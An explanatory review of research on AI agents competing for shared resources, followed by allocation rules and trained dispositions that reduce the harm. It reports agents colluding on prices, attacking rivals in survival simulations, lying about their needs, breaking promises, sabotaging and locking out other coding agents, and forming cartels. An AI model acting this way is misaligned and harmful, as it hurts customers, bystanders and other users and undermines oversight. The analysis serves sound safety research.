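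Truces can also harm people who gave the agents no instructions, such as customers who pay more when sellers avoid a price war. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list.

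Agreements between rivals are also often unstable. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 of them in the Vending-Bench Arena. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could communicate played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time. Similar agents may easily agree on a truce, but they may also all break it at once.

### Attacks when survival is at stake

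Agents might fight harder if losing a resource means they stop running. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested this in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of simple agents that gather food on a grid. Their agents were language models that used energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could move, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

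In the most extreme test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more from their environment. Staying still used one unit per step. If neither attacked, each could live for about 20 steps. If one immediately killed the other, it could live for about 40. Their combined lifespan was about 40 steps either way, so by this measure the situation was zero-sum.

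GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%, and the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. This is consistent with six trials per condition, in which case GPT-4o attacked in five of them.

The researchers also added one sentence to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o as a sign of genuine survival instincts, since the model attacked less when it treated the situation as a game. But a tendency that one sentence can mostly remove looks more like a response to the wording than an instinct. The drop may also be due to chance. If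 six attacks fell at random among twelve trials, a split between the two versions of the instructions at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 8% of the time.

In another test, the researchers told the agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area that would soon kill them. GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, which fits a preference for survival. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, although it had attacked its neighbour in half of the two-agent trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did, which conflicts with Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

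In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a much longer simulation run by their employer, the start-up Emergence AI. Ten agents lived in a virtual town for 15 days. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still let agents punch one another, steal credits and burn buildings. Four versions of the town each used a single model, and a fifth mixed all four models.

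| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | very few |

Fortune (2026) reported the 183 crimes in the Grok world, where all the agents died within four days. According to SAN, the Grok agents spent their time hurting one another instead of earning energy. The Gemini figure comes from SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*.

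Violence alone cannot explain why the Grok agents died. Ten agents over four days make at most 40 agent-days, so they committed at least 4.6 crimes per agent-day. The Gemini agents committed crimes at about the same rate, 683 in 150 agent-days, and all ten survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes but died because, according to SAN, they did not work out how to earn energy.

Most of the crimes do not look like competition for resources either. In the mixed world, agents committed 158 acts of violence, 55 arsons and 24 thefts. Only the thefts, about a tenth of the crimes, directly gave the attacker something it could use. Two agents based on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while a third Gemini agent committed three, so a couple of agents can determine how violent a whole world appears.

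Akkil and colleagues also compare how each model behaved among its own agents and among other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok world, but in 0.4% in the mixed world. The researchers suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained them. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on one representative run per world. The company that built the simulation says that repeated runs had similar overall outcomes, though the numbers differed. It also used cheaper versions of the models and makes no statistical claims about which model is best. The results are most useful as examples of what can happen, and they still need to be checked by someone outside the company.

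### False claims and broken promises

An agent that wants more of a shared supply can exaggerate its need instead of attacking anyone. In Emergence World, some agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when records showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 of these false claims in the Claude world, seven in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world. The Claude world had the most even though its agents committed no crimes.

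The agents in the Claude world also had more time to make false claims, because those in the Grok world died so early. The rate was 0.12 false claims per agent-day in the Claude world, compared with at least 0.10 in the Grok world. The two Claude agents in the mixed world had no confirmed deceptions. Such counts need careful checking. The researchers first searched for deception with a language model, which flagged some true reports of theft as lies. Only 12 of its 28 flags in the mixed world could be confirmed.

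Rivals have more opportunities to mislead one another when they negotiate. In the conquest game of O'Neill and colleagues, only one of four players can win, and each can start one private conversation per turn. Nothing enforces the deals they make. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to identify deception from the players' messages and the private reasoning of whoever started the conversation. By this measure, a baseline group of mixed language models deceived their partners in 20% of negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31%. But Gemini also kept 78% of its promises, compared with 70% for the baseline, so a player that deceives more often does not necessarily break more promises.

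The researchers also ran 82 games with one person and three language models. The people won 41.5% of them, while the baseline models won 22.0% from the same starting positions. People reached a deal in 73.5% of negotiations, compared with 94.0% for the models, and rarely promised to send troops to help an opponent. They kept 65% of their promises, which is not significantly different from the baseline models' 70%. The researchers could not measure how often people lied, because they had no record of people's private reasoning.

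O'Neill and colleagues then added a short piece of advice to the models' instructions and had them play 162 games with each version.

| Advice | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 21% | 71% |
| Use deception when necessary | 53 | 83% | 62% |
| Propose deals that favour you | 50 | 30% | 64% |
| Ask opponents for troops | 50 | 23% | 70% |
| Keep one partner throughout | 27 | 7% | 77% |

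Advice to deceive raised the number of wins by 17, but advice to ask for troops raised it by 14 while hardly increasing deception. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that lying works better than bargaining harder. The researchers tested five changes in all, including a ban on negotiation, and none of the differences in win rate would remain statistically significant after a simple correction for multiple comparisons.

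Agents that kept one partner deceived least and kept the most promises. This may be because lying does more harm to an agent that has to return to the same partner, but the advice also told them to keep returning whatever happened. These agents won fewer games than any other group in the table, although the drop from the baseline could be due to chance. In a game with one winner, a reliable partnership may help the partner more than the agent.

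A lie helps the liar only if someone believes it. Anthropic tested this by having a model make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source told useful lies at a fixed rate, without warning to the model. The reports overlapped, so a careful model could eventually notice that one source contradicted the others. When this rate was set higher, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An agent that lies to get resources would therefore gain less from lying to models that compare their sources.

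Emergence AI's second simulation, released in September 2026, had seven worlds, lasted 16 days and included staged attacks such as phishing and misinformation. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents in one scenario accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" an agent. Barkley does not say how often this happened or whether any agent gained resources from it, so the report is weak evidence about competition. It does suggest that an agent could easily remove a rival by spreading false information in a group that can vote to exclude its members.

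### Prompts, artificial settings and deployment

The instructions explain much of the behaviour in these experiments. A single sentence about deception raised its frequency from 21% to 83% of negotiations, and one about a game may have prevented most of GPT-4o's attacks. Because the percentages depend on the particular instructions, they are poor estimates of how often the same model would lie or attack in ordinary work.

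The available actions also matter. Masumori and Ikegami listed killing as an available action and gave the agents no task except to respond to a world where they needed energy to survive. Emergence World provided a tool for each crime but prohibited using these tools. O'Neill and colleagues told the models that only one player could win and that deals were not binding. In all three settings, an agent could reasonably treat hostile behaviour as part of the exercise.

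Anthropic's backend experiment is harder to explain in this way. The agents had an ordinary programming task, and they devised the sabotage using access they needed for their work. However, Anthropic made the conflict unavoidable by giving the agents incompatible instructions, and all three agents in an episode were copies of one model. If they had worked on separate copies of the backend, each could have finished its task, and a person could have chosen between the results. The experiment shows what these models can do when their instructions conflict, but not how often real instructions conflict so completely.

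Evidence from deployment would help most with that question. Anthropic writes that a behaviour it had observed in real deployments inspired the experiment, but it does not describe the behaviour, how common it was or what harm it did. The remark is a reason to take the problem seriously, but people outside the company cannot assess the problem from it. Barkley mentions a much better-known incident from 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, the victim was an outside company, not an agent competing for the same resource. Deployed programs do compete with one another in the speed races on the London Stock Exchange, but they win by being faster, not by disabling their rivals.

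A convincing case of sabotage outside a test would need records of each agent's task, what it knew about the other agent, and what it did to the other's work. Companies that use several coding agents may already have such records. One sign of a conflict would be different agents repeatedly reversing the same change, and whether their tasks were incompatible would be clear from their instructions. If one agent then restricted another's access when its own task did not require it, that would be good evidence of sabotage.

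## Allocation rules and agent dispositions that reduce the harm

The operator of a shared supply can set access rules that make excess units useless or expensive to an agent. Whoever trains the agent can also influence how much it tries to take, by training it to give weight to what others lose.

### More capacity

Twelve units are enough to end the competition between A and B, since neither can use more than six. Extra capacity is less effective when agents' demand grows with the supply. Suppose the owner doubles the capacity of the server that slows down under load, so that each unit is worth 24 minus the total in use. Five self-interested agents then take 4 units each instead of 2, and their total payoff rises from 20 to 80. But the best possible total also rises, from 36 to 144, so the agents still fall 44% short of it, as before. The benefit of an upgrade also depends on how many agents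 share it, and owners may respond by starting more of them.

### Quotas

In the ten-unit example, a cap of six units guarantees B at least four. A loses nothing, because it has no use for a seventh. The cap raises B's minimum chance of success from zero to 0.67. The table gives the expected number of successful tasks if A draws first and takes as much as the rule allows.

| Situation | No cap | Cap of six | Cap of five |
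|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit up to six raises the chance of success | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A task fails with fewer than six units | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| As in the first row, but two copies of A draw for the same task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A cap of five makes the split equal in the first case and wastes the whole supply in the second. So the operator needs to know something about the tasks before choosing a cap.

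In the third case, A gets around the quota by running as two copies. One draws six units, the other draws the remaining four, and B gets nothing. Software is easy to copy, so the cap has to apply to each owner, and the operator needs a reliable way to tell which agents belong to whom. Even then, an owner with ten tasks gets no more than an owner with one.

Lee and colleagues suggest caps or priority queues for cases where the agents of well-resourced users keep taking scarce appointment slots. Their position paper does not test either remedy.

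### Stated needs and queues

A fixed cap is also wasteful when needs vary. In the earlier reserve example, A needs eight units on one night in five and six on the others, but has to draw before it knows which. If it draws eight every night, the two agents complete 1.33 tasks on average. A strict cap of six raises this to 1.47. If A can instead draw six and ask for two more when it needs them, the average is 1.60.

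The third arrangement works only if A tells the truth about its need. Suppose the operator divides the ten units in proportion to what each agent claims. If A and B both need six and say so, each gets five. If A claims twelve, it gets 6.7 units and B gets 3.3. B then has a reason to claim twelve as well, which restores the equal split, but the operator can no longer learn from the claims what either agent needs.

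A better rule is to offer every agent an equal share and divide any units that some agents decline among the rest. If there are ten units and A needs eight while B needs three, B takes three and A gets seven. Claiming twenty would not get A an eighth unit. B could claim more than three, but it could not use the extra units, and a small charge per unit would discourage that. An agent can get around this rule too by copying itself. If A appears as two agents, and they and B each claim a full share, A gets two-thirds of the supply instead of half.

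Queues avoid having to compare claims, but a queue that serves whoever asks first rewards asking often, which is why Anthropic's agents flooded their job queue. Lee and colleagues warn that a turn-taking protocol that works for a few agents may break down in a larger population if agents learn to get in first by flooding the channel. Allowing only one open request per owner would remove that advantage. Taking turns is most useful when agents need a minimum amount of a resource to succeed. If A and B each need six units every night and there is only enough for one of them, an equal split leaves both short every night, while alternating lets each succeed every other night.

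### Prices and auctions

Any price above zero gives A a reason to stop at six units. A price can also determine who gets the units that both agents want. Suppose a finished task is worth $12 to each user, so each of the first six units is worth $2. Below $2 the agents want twelve units in total, and at $2 they will accept ten.

On the server that slows down under load, a fee can correct overuse. With two agents and no fee, each takes 4 units and gets a payoff of 16. A fee of 3 per unit makes 3 units each agent's best choice, bringing total use to the ideal level of 6. Each agent has 9 left after paying, so both are worse off than without the fee unless the owner returns the money. If the owner gives each a fixed payment of 9, both end up with 18. The payment must not depend on how much the agent uses, or it would cancel the fee.

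Auctions discourage agents from exaggerating their need, because an agent that bids too high may pay more than the resource is worth to it. Suppose A and B bid for one block of six units, and the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. The block is worth 8 to A and 5 to B. If both bid what the block is worth to them, A wins and pays 5. B could win by bidding 10, but it would pay 8 for something worth 5 to it. A gains nothing by bidding more than 8, because its own bid does not set the price it pays. The agents can still collude against the owner, for example if B agrees to bid zero and A shares the savings.

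The main objection to prices is that they favour the agent with the richer user. Suppose A's user has two tasks and would pay $60 for each, or $10 a unit, while B's user can pay only $2 a unit. At any price between $2 and $10, A buys all ten units. This is a good outcome if A's tasks are really worth more, but B's user may be offering less only because they have less money.

An operator can reduce this bias by first giving each user a right to five units and then letting them trade. A can still buy all of B's units, but B's user is paid for them. The operator could also issue everyone the same number of credits that have no use outside the system, so users can save them for urgent tasks regardless of their wealth. Both schemes again require the operator to recognise copies. Charging for access also does not ensure that everyone gets some. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues with twenty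 cheap hours, an $80 fee for changing the queue left the third agent with no finished jobs.

### Attainable utility preservation

Allocation rules need someone in charge of the supply, so an agent's own restraint matters more when nobody is. One way to build in restraint is attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it could still achieve. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) introduced the method, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) developed it further.

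The designer gives the agent its main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under that goal if it took action a in situation s and then did its best. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward R minus a scaled penalty:

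R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose A holds six units of compute, and B will draw the rest on the next step. A's auxiliary goals are four tasks that need two, four, six and eight units. A can do three of them with what it has, and all four if it takes two more units. The penalty is 1 and the scale is 3, so with Turner's default λ of 0.67, taking the units reduces A's reward by about 0.22. That is more than the 0.20 they added to its chance of success in the reserve example, so A would leave them for B.

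Gaining resources increases what an agent can achieve, so a penalty for decreases alone would not discourage accumulation. The absolute value in the formula penalizes increases too. But the penalty does not distinguish between units A needs and units it does not need. If B would otherwise draw first, the penalty also applies to the first six units A takes.

The timing of the comparison matters too. If B is not due for another five steps, A could do nothing now and still draw the units on the next step, so taking them immediately appears to change nothing and the penalty is zero. Turner found the same weakness in a test where an agent could disable its off-switch before anyone used it. He addressed this by comparing what the agent could achieve after taking the action and then waiting several steps with what it could achieve after only waiting.

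Turner tested the method in five small grid environments. An ordinary learning agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of them, for example by pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. The full version of attainable utility preservation avoided all five side effects and still completed its goal where the task allowed it. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. When λ was above 1, however, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so ended its ability to do anything else and the penalty for that outweighed the reward.

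Another version compared the agent's current options with those it had at the start. An agent using this version went out of its way to stop a moving pallet from reaching a person, because the delivery would have changed the agent's options. In a shared pool, this version could give A a reason to keep B from drawing anything. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later got good results in a larger simulated world with a single random auxiliary goal and modest overhead.

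None of the five grid tests involved a second agent competing for the same supply. The penalty also counts only the agent's own options. If A cancels B's booking on a machine that A can never use, A's auxiliary values may not change, in which case A would incur no penalty.

### Counting other agents' options

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other agents' expected rewards, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to an agent's own. In one experiment, two agents must each build a box in a factory that needs a key, and there is only one key. The second agent follows a fixed plan. The table shows the results as the first agent's coefficient rises.

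| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish agent leaves with the key. Returning it lowers the agent's own score by 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so the agent returns it if its coefficient on the other's score exceeds 1/90. If the coefficient exceeds 1, the agent also lets the other use the key first, which does not improve their combined score. Similarly, in the ten-unit example, any positive coefficient keeps A from taking a seventh unit, but A has a reason to give up its sixth only if it cares more about B's success than its own.

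It is hard for an agent to know what others want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent has a probability distribution over other agents' goals, but do not address how it would get a realistic one. Different agents' rewards may also be on different scales. Some versions can give the agent a reason never to finish, if finishing triggers the deduction for the harm it has done.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure how much a person's actions influence what happens next, which avoids having to guess the person's goals. They simulated an assistant that moves boxes for one user in a small grid while a bystander pursues their own goals. Depending on its abilities and objective, the assistant left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from an assistant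 that inferred its user's goal and could freeze the bystander.

The paper counts any drop in influence, however small, as a loss, so rates near 50% could arise even if assistants helped bystanders as often as they harmed them. The 96% rate is much harder to explain that way. When the same assistant tried to maximise the user's influence, the rate was 27%, so the objective mattered more than the power to freeze.

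Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence in 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximised only the user's influence harmed the bystander. Maximising the sum increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the user's reward to give up for the bystander, and weighting the two equally is only one option.

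### Aversion to unequal outcomes

Another disposition makes agents dislike inequality itself. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from economics. For N agents with rewards r, agent i's adjusted payoff is:

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The first deduction grows when others are ahead of the agent, and the second when the agent is ahead of others. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare these to envy and guilt. In the ten-unit example, any positive β makes A prefer 6/4 to 10/0. A's adjusted payoff is 1 − 0.33β at 6/4 and 0.83 at 5/5, so A gives up the sixth unit if β is above one half.

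Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing directly. Agents averse to earning more than others learned to keep the river clean, though two of the five did most of the cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby. Aversion to earning less than others worked better in this game, because agents with that aversion fined those who took too much. Even one such agent in a group of five could make the harvest sustainable. But each fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, a combined loss worth 51 apples, and the group lost a large number of points this way.

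In the newer *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven agents in a similar harvesting game with the same fines. Inequity-averse agents that could see one another's rewards did badly, finishing with a combined return of −1,935, about what 38 successful fines would produce if nobody picked any apples. Agents that valued others' gains did much better. One version had to estimate those gains from what it would have earned in the others' place, and it still earned twice the return of ordinary learners.

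Benevolence has its own drawback, since a high total can come with an unequal split of work and rewards. In a five-agent version of Cleanup, benevolent agents that saw everyone's rewards produced the most apples, 1,530, but two agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A group of inequity-averse agents that estimated one another's current and future gains produced about 12% less, and each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and got a fifth of the apples. This arrangement collapsed when the agents could see only part of the map, because their estimates of future gains became misleading.

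Comparing rewards also goes wrong when agents start from different positions. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three. An inequity-averse partner would feel "guilty" for getting the shorter sentence, despite having been betrayed. Demir and colleagues therefore measure each agent's reward relative to its own best and worst results before comparing rewards. They report that cooperation then emerges faster in unequal games.

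### Developers' published rules

Developers of language models also write down the dispositions they want their models to have. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways and to use the power it has with restraint. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to adopt accumulating compute, data or credentials as a goal in itself. Both companies revise these documents.

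Rules like these clearly exclude hoarding for its own sake. They give less guidance when an agent draws eight units as a reserve for an assigned task. A written rule also does not guarantee that agents will follow it, as the Claude agents showed when they locked one another out of a shared machine.

Training for other purposes can work against such rules. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in the Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist exploitation by other agents. Anthropic blamed this training together with business-specific training, and the behaviour reportedly disappeared when it left both out for Claude Opus 4.8, although that model still formed price cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The case still suggests that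 developers can change this behaviour a great deal, including by accident.

### Whether a restrained agent loses

A loses nothing by leaving a seventh unit it cannot use, but it does lose when it leaves units it could have used. In the restrain-or-grab game, an agent that always shows restraint does worse than a rival that always grabs, but better than it would by grabbing too. In other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, a restrained agent facing such a rival would do better by copying it.

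Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their "guilty" agents are easy to exploit, and that nearly the whole group must be guilty for the disposition to work. A single "envious" agent can be enough because it makes overuse less rewarding for others. Restraint is therefore more secure when it depends on others' restraint, and agents sacrifice least when they punish overuse by no longer holding back themselves.

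Suppose A and B play restrain-or-grab repeatedly, and both show restraint until one of them grabs. If A grabs, it gains 0.17 in that round. B then grabs in every later round, and A's best reply is to show restraint, which leaves it 0.17 worse off per round than under mutual restraint. A therefore gains nothing overall by grabbing if it expects at least one more round on average, which requires at least a 50% chance of another round after each one. B has a reason to carry out the punishment because it gets 1.00 in each round that A shows restraint.

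B can punish A only if it recognises A when they meet again. An agent that can return under a new name escapes the punishment, just as an agent that runs copies escapes a quota. Users also have a reason to choose a less considerate assistant if a considerate one finishes fewer of their tasks, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. A rule that applies to every agent avoids this problem, because nobody gains by switching assistants.

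### Shared signals and records

Agents that meet only once can sometimes avoid a collision by using a shared signal. In the restrain-or-grab game, suppose both agents see the same coin toss. Heads means that A grabs while B holds back, and tails means the reverse. Each gets 0.83 on average, compared with 0.75 if they choose at random independently. Neither has a reason to disobey, because the agent told to hold back would fall from 0.67 to 0.50 by grabbing, and the other would fall from 1.00 to 0.83 by holding back. No signal can give agents a reason to hold back in the five-agent server experiment by Huang and colleagues, because the highest request gets an agent the most compute whatever the others do.

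A record of past rounds is less useful without a rule about whose turn it is. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a game called Escape Room, where some agents must lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that others can leave and earn 10. Without a record, the same agents pulled the lever every time. With a running account of who had been ahead, the agents shared the losses, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible return because the agents had no rule for who should pull the lever next.

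Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common practices, and notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives. A forum alone is not enough. When Anthropic gave one to groups of up to 80 agents building a game together, agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, while agents based on newer models completed most of theirs. Agents can also use the same channels to negotiate truces, or to agree on terms that harm people outside the conversation.

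### When sellers stop competing

Competition between agents can benefit others, so reducing it is not always better. In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers with a private channel quickly agreed on minimum prices, and one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Sellers without one still matched each other's prices.

For example, suppose the wholesale price is 10 and ten buyers each want one item. The first would pay at most 11, the second 12, and so on up to 20. If competition brings the price down to 10, all ten buy, and together they pay 55 less than the most they would have paid. If the sellers agree on 15, only six buy, and that saving falls to 15. The sellers gain 30 of the 40 that buyers lose, and the other 10 is lost because four buyers no longer buy.

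The dispositions that protect an agent's rivals for a shared supply can also support this kind of agreement. Suppose two sellers charge 15 and earn 15 each. If one cuts its price to 14, it serves seven buyers and earns 28, while the other earns nothing. A selfish seller makes the cut, but a seller that values its rival's profit at more than 87% of its own does not, and neither does an inequity-averse seller with β above 0.46. If the seller that values its rival's profit gives the buyers' savings the same weight, however, it cuts the price at any weight up to 1. An agent that counts other agents' losses should therefore also count those of customers and bystanders.

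Collusion is difficult to prevent from outside, and Anthropic's ban on direct communication failed to stop it. Hiding current prices from rivals would make them harder to match, but buyers need to see them, and a seller's agent could pose as a buyer. Anderson warns against simply adding another model to penalise collusion during training, because agents may learn to collude more subtly if collusion still earns high rewards. Using different models for different sellers might also make price matching harder, since agents with the same model tend to make the same choices. Repeating the pricing game with mixed models could test this.
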